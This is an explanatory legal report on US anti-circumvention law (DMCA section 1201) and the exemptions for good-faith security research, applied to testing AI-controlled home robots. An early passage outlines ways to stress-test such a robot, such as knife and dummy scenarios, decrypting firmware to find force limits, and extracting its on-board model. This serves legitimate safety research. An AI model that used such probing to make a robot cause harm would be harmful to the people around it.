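# Legal safe harbors for independent adversarial testing of robots and other AI-controlled products

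## Independent testing and the ban on breaking software locks

Independent testers examine products without working for the companies that make them. When a product runs on software, they often can't see how it works without getting past a lock, such as an encrypted memory chip or a password on the port that service engineers use. US copyright law has prohibited breaking such locks since 2000, with exceptions that determine much of what outsiders may lawfully learn about cars, medical devices and now robots. These exceptions are one form of safe harbor, a rule or promise that protects people from stated legal consequences if they meet stated conditions.

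A laboratory might buy a home robot to find out whether anyone could make it hurt somebody. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, put the price of NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, at $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription, and expected it in American homes towards the end of 2026. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that NEO was on sale by October, but was controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Its hands have touch sensors and force control, though Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, thought the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Force control lets a robot hand hold a glass without crushing it, so a laboratory interested in injuries would want to know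 what it takes to switch it off.

A robot like this is an embodied AI product, a physical product whose movements are chosen by an AI model, at least while no operator is steering. For legal analysis, it helps to divide the robot into layers. Makers differ in what they lock, so the last column below shows where locks are likely in a home robot and does not describe NEO.

| Layer | What it does | Where a lock may sit |
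|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Built-in software that starts the machine and drives its parts | Encrypted storage; a start-up check that rejects altered code |
| On-board model | AI model, stored and run on the robot, that turns images and requests into movements | An encrypted model file; a password on the engineers' port |
| Remote service | The maker's servers, updates and human operators | Account logins and encrypted connections |
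| Sensors and motors | Cameras, touch sensors, joints, hands | Usually nothing on the part itself, but a motor's controller chip may carry locked firmware of its own |

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, in order to find and report the weakness. A fair amount of it doesn't require breaking a software lock. For example, the laboratory can leave a knife on the counter and ask the robot to tidy up, or put a child-sized dummy in its path. Locks become an obstacle when the laboratory wants to know why the robot acted as it did, or how much worse it could behave. To find the force limit, the laboratory may have to decrypt the firmware. To test the on-board model in ten thousand simulated kitchens, which avoids damaging $20,000 robots, it needs a readable copy of the model. Testing the remote service raises a separate legal issue, because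 the servers belong to somebody else and computer crime law protects them.

### Four kinds of safe harbor

People use "safe harbor" for arrangements of very unequal strength. With an exemption, a tester who meets the conditions has broken no rule. A defence in court gives weaker protection, because the tester has done something the law forbids on its face and, if the maker sues, she must pay to prove the facts that excuse her. Fair use, copyright's allowance for some unlicensed copying for purposes such as research and criticism, works this way when an owner sues for infringement. The difference can be smaller in practice, since a tester who relies on an exemption may still have to convince a judge that she kept to its terms.

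Prosecutors sometimes publish a policy on which cases they will not bring. Such a policy is useful, but prosecutors can change it, and it does not prevent private lawsuits. A maker's promise not to sue good-faith testers covers only that company's own claims. Robots typically contain software from several suppliers, and a supplier who never signed the promise can still go to court, as can the government.

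### What section 1201 forbids

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026), it was meant to encourage copyright owners to release their works digitally by giving them legal protection against unauthorised access.

The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Its definitions are broad. An access control is any measure that, in its ordinary operation, requires information, a process or a treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Passwords and encryption both qualify, and the law sets no minimum strength for a lock beyond this definition. Circumvention means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding,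 bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority. A tester can violate the ban without infringing copyright.

A separate ban covers anyone who makes, imports, offers or provides tools for circumventing software locks. A tool falls under the ban if it is designed primarily for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention. The ban covers services as well as devices and programs, so it could apply to a specialist hired by a laboratory to break a robot's software locks.

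Congress banned the tools for breaking copy controls, the locks that only stop copying, but unlike with access controls, it did not ban the act of breaking them. The copying that follows may still be infringement. This distinction seldom helps a tester, because the locks on products usually control access as well. The Copyright Office gives the lock on DVDs as an example of one that does both. Encrypted firmware is much the same, since someone who can't read it can't usefully copy it either.

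Section 1201, a law against film piracy, also governs the software in a car engine because it covers "a work protected under this title", and computer programs are copyrighted works. The code that times the fuel injection qualifies even though hardly anybody wants to pirate it. Once the manufacturer encrypts that code, an owner who decrypts it has circumvented an access control. Owning the car does not give her the copyright in its software. The security company Rapid7 (2017) called liability under section 1201 arguably broader than liability under the main federal computer crime law because section 1201 applies to software on devices the researcher may own, whereas computer crime law generally concerns other people's computers.

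Congress could have written a narrower ban. British law excludes locks on computer programs from its ban on circumvention, but still covers at least some creative content that programs generate, such as video game graphics. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Study* (2016) raised this as a possible model for the United States. It also asked for views on an exemption for programs that are "not a conduit to protectable expression", meaning programs with no film, song or game behind the lock. Most robot firmware would qualify. Congress has not adopted the British model or the exemption.

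### Who may sue, and for how much

Any person injured by a violation may sue in federal court. The plaintiff may choose either actual damages plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, device or service. If the violator breaks the law again within three years of a judgment, the court may triple the award. The court may reduce or cancel the award if the violator proves that she did not know, and had no reason to know, that she was breaking the law. It must cancel the damages if a nonprofit educational institution proves the same.

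These sums are modest for one robot, since the maximum for a single act is an eighth of NEO's price. The other remedies probably worry a small laboratory more. While the case is pending, a judge may impound any device that she has reasonable cause to believe was part of a violation, including the robot and perhaps the computers used to unlock it. When the case ends, she may order the impounded devices destroyed and make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. She may also issue injunctions, but not a prior restraint on speech that the First Amendment protects, so a tester's equipment is at greater risk than her conference talk.

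Criminal penalties apply only to someone who acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty is a $500,000 fine and five years in prison for a first offence, and a $1,000,000 fine and ten years for a later one. Nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions and public broadcasters are exempt from these penalties. A university laboratory therefore faces much less criminal risk than a security firm that sells its findings. But the exemption is for the institution, and Congress did not expressly extend it to the professor or student who does the work.

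### The permanent exemptions

The statute contains several standing exemptions. Our laboratory would have trouble using any of the three that seem written for testers.

Section 1201(f), on reverse engineering, allows a lawful user of a program to break a lock solely to find out what an independently created program needs to work with it. Someone writing a new control app for the robot could use this provision, but testing whether the robot can break a wrist is not seeking interoperability. In 2015 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, also noted that the provision covers circumvention to identify and analyse the elements needed for interoperability, but does not address circumvention after that analysis is over.

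Section 1201(g) exempts research into flaws in the encryption applied to copyrighted works. The researcher must have obtained her copy lawfully, must need the circumvention for the research, must have made a good-faith effort to get permission first, and must break no other law. A court would also consider her training, how she spread the results, and whether and when she notified the copyright owner. The Register doubted that researchers could always meet these requirements. The exemption doesn't fit robot testing unless the laboratory suspects a flaw in the encryption itself.

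The remaining exemption, section 1201(j) on security testing, comes closest to covering this work. It permits access to a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigating or correcting of a security flaw or vulnerability, with the authorisation of the computer's owner or operator. On a natural reading, a laboratory that has bought the robot outright can authorise itself. But the Register noted in 2015 that it may be hard to identify the relevant owner, and that getting permission may be impractical even when the owner is known. A laboratory on the $499 subscription would presumably need 1X's consent, and if a 1X employee is steering the robot through a headset, it is also unclear who counts as the operator.

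Two further factors bear on whether a tester qualifies. The first is whether she used what she learned solely for the security of the computer's owner or operator, or shared it directly with the developer. The second is whether she handled it in a way that does not help infringement or other lawbreaking. A laboratory that wants to warn every other household with the same robot fits the first factor poorly, and the Register thought it uncertain how both factors apply to at least some security research. The exemption is also unavailable if the test violates any other applicable law. Section 1201(j) lets testers make and share tools for such testing, but only if the tool "does not otherwise violate" the tool ban, a condition that removes much of the permission.

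In 2015 the Register of Copyrights concluded that the security-testing exemption in section 1201(j) did not seem "sufficiently robust in light of the perils of today's connected world". Bills introduced that year would have deleted the lists of factors from both the encryption and the security-testing exemptions. In June 2017 the Copyright Office reported to Congress that the basic framework of section 1201 was sound, but according to its *Section 1201 Study* page, it also recommended expanding both exemptions. The factors and the authorisation requirement are still in the statute.

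Section 1201(e), a less obvious exemption, is much broader. It lifts all of section 1201, including the ban on tools, for lawfully authorised investigative, protective or information-security work by government employees and by people under contract to federal, state or local government. A laboratory that a safety regulator had hired to examine the robot might well qualify, but one acting only on its own concerns would not.

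### The three-yearly rulemaking

When no permanent exemption fits, a tester needs a temporary one. Congress set up the triennial rulemaking, in which the Librarian of Congress may suspend the circumvention ban for three years for users of a particular class of works. Legislators described it as a "fail-safe" to keep the ban from blocking lawful uses. The rulemaking cannot suspend the ban on circumvention tools, and a temporary exemption does not protect anyone against claims under other laws or the rest of copyright law.

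The tenth round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) describes each step. The round begins with petitions, which were due on August 24, 2026. A petition for a new exemption is brief and doesn't need a full legal argument. The Office then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, which groups the proposals into classes and lists the legal and factual questions the Office wants answered.

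Three rounds of written comments follow, and they largely decide whether a petition succeeds. Supporters submit their full case with evidence, opponents respond with theirs, and supporters reply without raising anything new. The Office then holds online public hearings on whatever it still finds unclear. Afterwards it may send participants written questions and hold recorded meetings with them. The Register must also consult the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) and report its views. She then sends the Librarian a written recommendation with draft text, and the Librarian adopts the final rule.

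The ninth round opened on June 8, 2023 and ended nearly seventeen months later with the final rule of October 28, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The Office received 38 petitions for renewal and 11 for new or expanded exemptions, which it grouped into seven classes. It also received about 50 written submissions and heard from 41 people from 19 groups over three days of hearings. NTIA sent its advice about a month before the final rule. These numbers are small for a federal proceeding that covers everything from film clips to car software, and a few well-prepared researchers can make a difference.

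Whoever wants an exemption must show that, more likely than not, the ban will hurt users' ability to make noninfringing uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. Our laboratory must therefore define the class, perhaps as programs that operate household robots. It must show that its intended use infringes no copyright, usually by arguing fair use. It must also show that the ban is what prevents that use, because the price of robots or a clause in the sales contract is not grounds for an exemption.

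The Librarian must also examine five factors:

1. how available copyrighted works are for use;
2. how available works are for nonprofit archives, preservation and education;
3. the ban's effect on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research;
4. the effect of circumvention on the market for the works or their value;
5. any other factor the Librarian considers appropriate.

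Testers rely on the third factor. Copyright owners rely on the fourth, which ought to be weak for firmware that nobody sells apart from the machine, though a maker might argue differently about an on-board model that was very expensive to train. The fifth has no stated limit, so concerns that have little to do with copyright, such as physical safety, can enter a copyright proceeding. The Office can also narrow a class by the kind of use or user, so a "class of works" may include conditions on who does the testing and how.

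Renewing an exemption is much easier. Since the seventh round, anyone with relevant personal knowledge can request renewal by submitting a paragraph or two of explanation and a signed declaration that nothing material has changed. The Office recommends renewal unless an opponent shows, with more than speculation, that new legal or factual developments undermine the old record. Renewal preserves the existing wording, so a laboratory that wants to widen even one phrase to cover another kind of robot test must file a new petition and prove its case from scratch.

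## The 2015 decision on car and medical device software

Researchers first won a broad exemption for testing cars, medical implants and consumer devices in the sixth round of the rulemaking, which ended in October 2015. The Librarian had granted two narrower exemptions, in 2006 for copy-protected music CDs and in 2010 for video games on personal computers, but both covered security flaws that the locks themselves created. In the 2015 round, researchers asked to look for flaws in any software the locks protected.

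The U.S. Copyright Office received 44 petitions in this round, sorted nearly all of them into 27 classes, and heard 63 witnesses over seven days in Los Angeles and Washington. The Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2015), which announced the final rule, reports nearly 40,000 comments, though most were short statements of support or opposition with little evidence. Maria Pallante, then the Register of Copyrights, explained her conclusions in a 403-page recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015).

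Three of the classes concerned testers. Class 22 covered vehicle software, Class 27A covered software in medical devices, and Class 25 covered software in general. Because Class 25 was broad enough to include the other two, the Register analysed all three together.

### Who asked, and what stood in their way

Professor Matthew Green filed one of the two petitions for the general exemption, and five other academics, Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Edward Felten, Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger, filed the other. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed the vehicle petition. The Medical Device Research Coalition, a group of patients and researchers, filed the medical device petition.

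According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the locks they described included encryption, code deliberately made hard to read, checks that run while the program is working, and dongles, which are small hardware keys that a program needs in order to start. Some makers had disabled the access ports on the circuit board. In a car, such locks restrict access to the electronic control units, the small computers that manage ignition, braking and engine power.

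Most medical implants had lacked locks, so testing them had rarely raised a copyright question. This was changing, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had advised manufacturers to add passwords, code authentication and encrypted wireless links. The advice was sensible, but the locks added to protect patients also brought more devices under section 1201.

The Office used "security research" broadly to include the study of flaws that make a device malfunction, even if no intruder could exploit them. On that reading, the term covers research on a home robot that squeezes too hard because of a programming error, as well as research on one that a burglar could control. However, the exemption that the Register eventually drafted refers only to a "security flaw or vulnerability", so the broader meaning appears in her explanation but not in the definition.

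Much of the evidence came from researchers describing work they had avoided because of legal risk. NTIA (2015) quoted several of them in its advice to the Register. Salvatore Stolfo, an academic, wanted to study insecure internet routers but held off after lawyers warned him about section 1201. Another researcher was examining a secure radio system used by government agencies. A lawyer advised that building a tool to extract the firmware might break the law, so the researcher looked only for weaknesses visible in the published specifications. Mark Stanislav wrote that companies had used the statute against him when he tried to privately report flaws in products for small children.

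Jay Radcliffe, a security consultant with type 1 diabetes, studied only the parts of medical devices that had no locks. He considered insulin pumps too unsafe to wear, so he injected himself by hand many times a day. Charlie Miller, a vehicle security researcher, testified that he knew of others who were interested in the field but avoided it for fear of legal trouble. Researchers who did publish sometimes did not name the cars they had tested.

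General Motors dismissed all this as anecdotal. It pointed out that Texas Instruments had contacted researchers' universities to try to stop the researchers from disclosing flaws in one of its products, and had failed. The criticism is partly fair, since the witnesses wanted the exemption and nobody had counted abandoned projects. But research that never happens is hard to detect, and a law can deter people even if almost nobody sues under it. Green told the hearing that a graduate student who gets a threatening letter is more likely to comply than to argue about what Congress intended.

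### The argument for an exemption

The case came down to four claims:

1. Copying and studying a product's software to find flaws is fair use, or otherwise does not infringe copyright.
2. The circumvention ban stops people from doing it.
3. The permanent exemptions do not reliably protect them.
4. The research does little harm to the market for the software.

The Register accepted all four for the kinds of product on which she had evidence.

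To decide whether copying is fair use, courts weigh its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. On the first factor, General Motors argued that publishing details of a car's controls would lead even well-meaning owners to make dangerous modifications. The Register thought this factor favoured the researchers because their copying served academic inquiry, criticism and comment, which the fair use statute names as favoured purposes. The Register also considered much of the copying "transformative", meaning that it put the program to a new use instead of replacing the original.

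General Motors also called vehicle software highly creative work by specialised engineers. The Register replied that code operating a phone, a car or an implant is largely functional, and copyright protects functional works less strongly than novels or films. The amount copied was the researchers' weakest point, because they usually have to copy the whole program. However, courts had allowed complete copying where a transformative purpose required it. In *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 case about decoding video games, the court gave the amount little weight because nobody could study the functional parts without making a copy. The Register therefore counted the amount only slightly against the researchers.

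These findings concern control code. Nobody asked the Register in 2015 whether copying a robot's on-board model would be fair use, and a maker could try to argue that the findings don't cover models.

Vehicle testers had a second argument under section 117 of the Copyright Act, which lets the owner of a copy of a program make another if that is an essential step in using it with a machine. It also allows archival copies, which a tester can use to restore a car's software after an experiment. But the buyer of a machine may own the hardware and only license the software. Two appeals courts had set different tests for who owns a copy. Under *Krause v. Titleserv*, ownership depends on practical signs, such as whether the buyer paid substantially for the copy, may keep it forever and may destroy it. Under *Vernor v. Autodesk*, a user is a licensee rather than an owner if the copyright owner specifies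 that the user has a license, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable limits on use.

The carmakers had written licences for some entertainment and telematics systems (telematics combines satellite positioning with a wireless link, for services such as roadside assistance). They had almost none for the software in the rest of the car. A General Motors witness conceded that licensing all the control units would be very difficult, if not impossible. The Register concluded that many drivers probably own their copies of the software. Under *Vernor*, the conclusion could be different if a robot maker's contract forbids transfer of the software, so a laboratory would be safer relying on fair use.

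**The effect of the ban.** Opponents of the exemption said outside research was flourishing with the makers' consent. The Auto Alliance, a carmakers' association, described independent work on vehicle security as a growth business. Medical manufacturers pointed to university centres, hired security firms and an FDA workshop. Researchers answered that a company that gives permission can also delay or block publication. Bellovin's university did not let him accept a grant on those terms.

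The Register agreed that much authorised research was taking place, but she found the ban still had a substantial adverse effect. It discouraged universities and government bodies from funding work that might be illegal. Her finding on implants was more of a prediction, because the locks were only starting to spread.

Her finding had limits that still matter to robot testers. The evidence mostly covered voting machines and consumer products such as webcams, smoke alarms and a Wi-Fi voicemail toy that strangers could break into. The academics had also mentioned nuclear plants, industrial control systems, air traffic control and traffic lights, but they did not show how the ban was holding back research on such systems or why testers could not ask the owners for permission.

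The Register had doubts about the permanent exemptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, and one of those doubts affects every product with a computer inside. Section 1201(j) permits "accessing a computer, computer system, or computer network". She found it unclear whether this covers examining a program that runs on a car or an implant, because Congress seemed to have been thinking of firewalls and antivirus software. The Office had found the same uncertainty when it considered CDs in 2006 and video games in 2010. The software industry's trade association argued that any gap was for Congress to fill, but the Register thought the uncertainty was reason enough to consider a temporary exemption.

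Manufacturers predicted several kinds of commercial losses. AdvaMed, which represents medical device companies, expected trade secret theft and knock-off products. General Motors said carmakers would have to redesign their security after each publication and would invest less in new software. John Deere, which makes tractors, thought buyers of used vehicles would worry about what the previous owner had done to the code.

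The researchers answered that nobody buys a car's braking software except as part of a car, and the researcher has already bought the car. If revealing a defect reduces sales, the loss comes from criticism, and the Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) that copyright does not protect against such losses. The Register considered the feared loss of reputation to be outside copyright's concern and judged the effect on the market to be neutral or slightly favourable, since a corrected product may be worth more.

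Of the five statutory factors, availability of works slightly favoured the researchers, education favoured them, and research strongly favoured them. The market factor counted for little either way. The opponents had put most of their effort into the fifth factor, which was open-ended.

### The safety objections

The carmakers mainly feared that attackers would use published research as instructions. General Motors said that telling the manufacturer first would not be enough, because many owners ignore recalls. A group representing intellectual property owners made a similar point about implants. A pacemaker may stay in a patient for as long as 15 years, and a software correction may take one to two years to develop and get approved by the FDA. Until then, the patient would still have a device with a publicly known flaw.

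Supporters replied that secrecy does not remove a flaw, and that companies ignore flaws more easily when researchers cannot publish. They also said that good-faith researchers already practise coordinated disclosure. The Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the general exemption, confirmed that in every example supporters cited, the researcher had told the company before telling the public. The Medical Device Research Coalition argued that programming errors in implants endangered patients more than attackers did, and cited research linking hundreds of deaths to software-related failures.

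These replies are convincing for a webcam that its maker can update overnight, but less so for an implant, because fixing one may take longer than a researcher would normally wait before publishing.

Another concern was that the testing itself could hurt someone. News reports had suggested that a researcher tampered with an airliner's systems in flight, and the Office asked about this at the hearing. The supporters all condemned such tampering. Green wrote afterwards that good-faith researchers never test implants while they are inside patients, or vehicles while other people are using them. The medical coalition added that it did not want devices to go to patients after being tested. The two sides largely agreed on these points, and the Register turned their agreement into conditions for the exemption.

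Opponents also said an exemption would undermine other regulators. General Motors warned that bypassing emissions locks could violate the Clean Air Act. AdvaMed noted that manufacturers stay responsible for devices that others have altered. The researchers answered that all those laws would remain in force.

Neither side wanted the Office to write detailed rules on disclosure. Some researchers suggested following two international standards on handling vulnerabilities, ISO 29147 and ISO 30111, while others opposed any requirement on First Amendment grounds. General Motors wanted manufacturers to have time to fix flaws before publication, but conceded that any disclosure standard could raise free speech problems.

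### What the regulators wrote

In May 2015 the U.S. Copyright Office wrote to the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the FDA to ask whether they wished to comment. The Office reported that all three expressed serious reservations.

EPA went furthest and urged the Register to reject the vehicle exemptions. It said most people who alter engine software want more power or better fuel economy, and their changes often increase emissions. EPA was already taking action against sellers of equipment that defeats emissions controls, and thought it could do so more effectively if circumvention stayed illegal. This argument about modifying cars applies much less to someone who studies the code in a laboratory.

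The FDA's letter was more useful to anyone drafting a rule. The agency objected that the proposals did not distinguish "bench top" testing, on a device that no patient uses or will use, from testing a device in clinical use. It also worried that regulators would struggle to tell good-faith researchers from malicious ones.

The Department of Transportation saw some benefit in publishing good-faith research, but worried that researchers might not appreciate the safety consequences of their work or how long it takes to get a fix into vehicles. Limiting disclosure or allowing enough time for a response might address this concern. In discussing vehicle modification, the department also noted that the federal ban on disabling regulated safety equipment applies to manufacturers, distributors, dealers and repair businesses, but not to private individuals. This makes it less certain that other laws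 would deal with any danger.

NTIA agreed with the Register that the research was probably fair use, that fear of lawsuits was deterring it, and that the permanent exemptions were inadequate. They disagreed on three points. NTIA wanted the exemption to cover computer programs on any device. It thought emissions and vehicle safety should be left to the agencies that regulate them and should not weigh heavily in a copyright proceeding. It also doubted that delaying the exemption would help, because a delay would prolong a harm the researchers had already proved.

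The Register conceded that the safety concerns had only a tenuous link to copyright. She wrote that the rules for such research "hardly seem the province of copyright" and that Congress or other agencies should debate them. Yet she felt she could not ignore what those agencies had told her, and found that the fifth factor weighed against the researchers. She narrowed and postponed the exemption rather than refusing it.

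### The Jeep and Volkswagen

Two famous cases broke while she was deliberating, after the hearings had closed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 19–29, 2015 | Public hearings |
| July 17 | EPA opposes the vehicle exemptions |
| July 21 | *Wired* reports the remote hack of a Jeep |
| August 18 | The FDA sends its comments |
| September 9 | The Department of Transportation sends its comments |
| September 18 | NTIA sends its advice; EPA accuses Volkswagen |
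| October 8 | The Register sends her recommendation |
| October 28 | The Librarian adopts the final rule |

In July, Charlie Miller, who had testified in May, and his colleague Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a *Wired* reporter was driving it on a highway. They got in through the car's Uconnect entertainment system and could interfere with the steering, brakes and transmission. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

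NTIA cited the hack as evidence that manufacturers' own testing misses serious flaws. The Register mentioned it only in a footnote, noting that it was not part of the record. But Miller had already described earlier research in which an attacker entered a car through its Bluetooth or cellular connection and locked the brakes. That testimony helped persuade the Register to include entertainment and telematics systems in the research exemption, although she left them out of a separate exemption for vehicle repair.

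The Volkswagen scandal became public on September 18, when EPA accused the company of installing software that recognised official emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during those tests. Two months earlier, EPA had argued for keeping the locks on engine software. The Register's analysis of the three research proposals does not mention Volkswagen.

The Volkswagen scandal only partly supports the argument that researchers needed the exemption. Engineers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road, which required no circumvention. Reading the code would have helped explain the cause. In answering EPA's letter, the Register pointed out that the agency could have read the code, or hired someone to read it, under the permanent exemption for government investigations. An independent laboratory acting on its own suspicion did not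 have that protection.

### The rule and its delay

The Librarian adopted an exemption based on the Register's recommendation. Her text, as the U.S. Copyright Office published it, covered programs on three kinds of lawfully acquired machine:

- devices designed primarily for individual consumers, with voting machines included in this group;
- motorized land vehicles, which takes in tractors and trucks as well as cars;
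- medical devices designed for whole or partial implantation, and the personal monitoring systems that go with them.

The medical category covered partially implanted devices, so it included insulin pumps and continuous glucose monitors as well as pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. It covered their monitoring systems only if these were portable or home units, not a hospital's central equipment. It did not include ventilators or hospital infusion pumps. Supporters of the general exemption had mentioned such machines in passing but had given no specific evidence that anyone needed to break their digital locks.

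The decision allowed testing only on implants and monitors that no patient was using or would use later. This limit followed the FDA's distinction. It was slightly broader than a ban on testing inside the body, because it also barred a laboratory from testing a pacemaker on the bench and then returning it to a hospital's stock.

For every kind of device, the tester had to circumvent the lock solely for good-faith security research and work in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The Register said this excluded, for example, testing cars on public roads. The Jeep demonstration on the highway would presumably not have qualified, although the same experiment on a closed track might have.

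The tester also had to use what she learned primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of device or its users, and could not handle it in a way that facilitated copyright infringement. The Register set no deadline for telling the manufacturer, but wrote that the exemption would not cover research that was disclosed irresponsibly. The circumvention also could not violate any applicable law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer crime statute. A tester who broke an unrelated rule could therefore lose the exemption as well. Later rulemaking rounds changed several of these conditions.

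The consumer category would have covered a home robot but not a factory arm. The Register said that if the same program ran on both consumer and industrial devices, a researcher could study it only on the consumer device. This distinction was based on the evidence petitioners had supplied and had little to do with danger, since both machines would have the same flaw.

Even researchers who met every condition had to wait twelve months, until October 2016, because the Register wanted to give other agencies time to respond. She let the exemption for voting machines take effect immediately because nobody had raised a public safety concern about them and a presidential election was coming. She believed that the power to refuse an exemption included the lesser power to postpone it. NTIA had found no clear support for this in the legislative history.

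When the Register imposed the same twelve-month delay on vehicle repair, she described it as the shortest period that would reasonably let other agencies act. NTIA had warned that a delay of more than a few months would leave too little time to judge an exemption's effects before the next rulemaking. Petitioners had to file about a year before a new rule was due, so researchers who waited until October 2016 would have had roughly one year of lawful testing to cite when they asked for the exemption again.

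## What the current research exemption allows, term by term

A laboratory that wants to decrypt a robot's software can now rely on a much broader exemption than researchers won in 2015. The Librarian of Congress dropped the list of eligible devices in 2018, and in 2021 she dropped the condition that circumvention must break no other law. She adopted the 2021 wording again in October 2024, and it is now at 37 C.F.R. § 201.40(b)(18).

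The text in the Federal Register has three parts. The first lifts the circumvention ban for computer programs in two situations. A tester may work on a "lawfully acquired device or machine on which the computer program operates", or on a "computer, computer system, or computer network" with its owner's or operator's authorisation. In both situations, she may break the lock "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research".

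The second part defines that research as accessing a program solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The tester must work "in an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". She must use what she learns "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of machine or its users, and must not use or keep it in a way that "facilitates copyright infringement". The third part provides that she may still be liable under other laws.

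| Condition | 2015 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, implants and their monitors | Any lawfully acquired device; other systems with permission |
| Implants | Only those no patient uses or will use | No special rule |
| Setting | A "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm | An environment designed to avoid harm |
| Other laws | Circumvention must break none | Breaking one does not end the exemption |
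| Start | After 12 months, except for voting machines | No delay |

### Any device, but only its programs

Matthew Green, Edward Felten, Alex Halderman and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked for most of these changes in the 2018 round. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, they said the device list was holding back research on building automation, bank cryptography, aircraft electronics, traffic control, toll collection and medical devices outside the body. These systems used the same kinds of locks that the Office had considered in 2015.

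The Software Alliance objected that researchers had still not explained why they could not ask the copyright owners for permission. Karyn Temple, then the Acting Register, answered that an owner may not want anyone to test its program. Other opponents argued that "all software" was too broad because the statute allows exemptions only for a particular class of works. Temple replied that the 2015 list reflected the limited evidence in that round, and that limiting the exemption to security research made the class particular enough.

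She also gave little weight to the public safety concerns that had led to the twelve-month delay in 2015. The Office had since announced that it would generally not consider health, safety and environmental concerns in these proceedings. The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section, the only other federal agency to comment in 2018, agreed. It wrote that Congress had not created the copyright law to protect voting machines or road safety, and that flaws in industrial network equipment may endanger the public more than flaws in consumer goods.

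Factory robots, commercial drones and hospital infusion pumps therefore now qualify, but the exemption still covers only computer programs. Temple excluded databases, which copyright law treats as compilations, because she saw no evidence that security researchers needed to unlock them.

That limit could matter for embodied AI products. A robot's on-board model consists largely of weights, the numbers set during training, and a maker might argue that an encrypted file of weights is data, not a program. It could point out that the neighbouring exemption for medical device repair covers "related data files", while the research exemption has no such words. Nobody discussed AI models in the 2018 debate over the class.

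### Lawful acquisition

Felten and Halderman wanted to delete the words "lawfully acquired". They imagined a vendor who sells a machine under a contract that forbids resale. If the buyer sells it anyway to a researcher who doesn't know about the contract, the vendor might claim the researcher acquired it unlawfully.

Temple kept the phrase requiring lawful acquisition. The finding of fair use depended on researchers obtaining their copies lawfully, because widespread unlawful acquisition could harm the software's market. She also found no record of a dispute like the one Felten and Halderman described. But she explained that the phrase "requires only that the acquisition not be in violation of law", and that the tester need not own the device or its software. The Justice Department likewise thought eligibility should not depend on contract terms that restrict use of the hardware.

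Under this reading, a laboratory should be able to test a second-hand infusion pump even if the manufacturer forbade the hospital to resell it, but a stolen pump would not qualify.

A leased car should also qualify, because the driver obtained it lawfully even though the leasing company still owns it. A separate exemption, for access to vehicle data, expressly covers "owners and lessees". The research exemption does not mention lessees, but this probably does not matter, because it depends on how someone got the machine. If the lease forbids tampering, the leasing company may sue for breach of contract, but the breach alone should not disqualify the driver from the exemption.

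The same reasoning helps a laboratory that rents its robot by subscription. The vehicle repair exemption excludes programs that owners access "through a separate subscription service", but the research exemption has no such exclusion.

Temple's explanation appears in her recommendation, not in the regulation, so a tester would have to persuade a judge to follow it. In 2021 NTIA supported deleting the condition because ambiguities in the law could expose even a researcher who had done her best to obtain a device legitimately to liability. The Justice Department preferred to keep the condition, and Shira Perlmutter, by then the Register, kept it.

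Temple refused Green's request for a broader finding that people who own a device typically own the copy of the software inside. That finding would have helped testers by bringing in section 117, the copyright provision for owners of program copies. She found too little evidence that owners of devices in general own the software copies, and election companies had shown that they license their software. So outside the vehicle cases, the exemption rests on fair use.

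### Systems a tester cannot buy

Researchers can't buy some systems and take them home as they could a thermostat. For these systems, such as the heating controls of an office tower, the 2018 rule added the option of working with authorisation from the system's owner or operator, who need not hold the copyright in the software.

Temple took the wording from section 1201(j), the permanent exemption for security testing. When Congress wrote that provision, it compared security testing to testing a door lock. A customer may try the lock in the shop with the shop's consent, or buy it and test it at home, but may not test the lock on somebody else's door without permission. Researchers told the Office that they already asked building and system owners for permission before testing.

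Their one example of research for which asking permission would be impractical was internet-wide scanning, in which a researcher makes a few harmless connection attempts to each of a vast number of public computers. Temple was not convinced that this involved breaking a lock on a copyrighted work, so she made no allowance for it.

The owner's permission can make a test possible when the maker won't agree to one. Halderman testified that some local governments had wanted independent tests of their voting systems, but the makers had refused permission, or the governments had not asked because they expected a refusal. As far as section 1201 is concerned, a city that operates the system can now authorise the test itself, and a hospital can do the same for the network that connects its pumps.

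In the 2021 round, HackerOne, which helps organisations receive reports of security flaws, raised the problem that researchers do not acquire the machines that run websites. Perlmutter answered in the U.S. Copyright Office's recommendation that year that authorised access to the website is enough.

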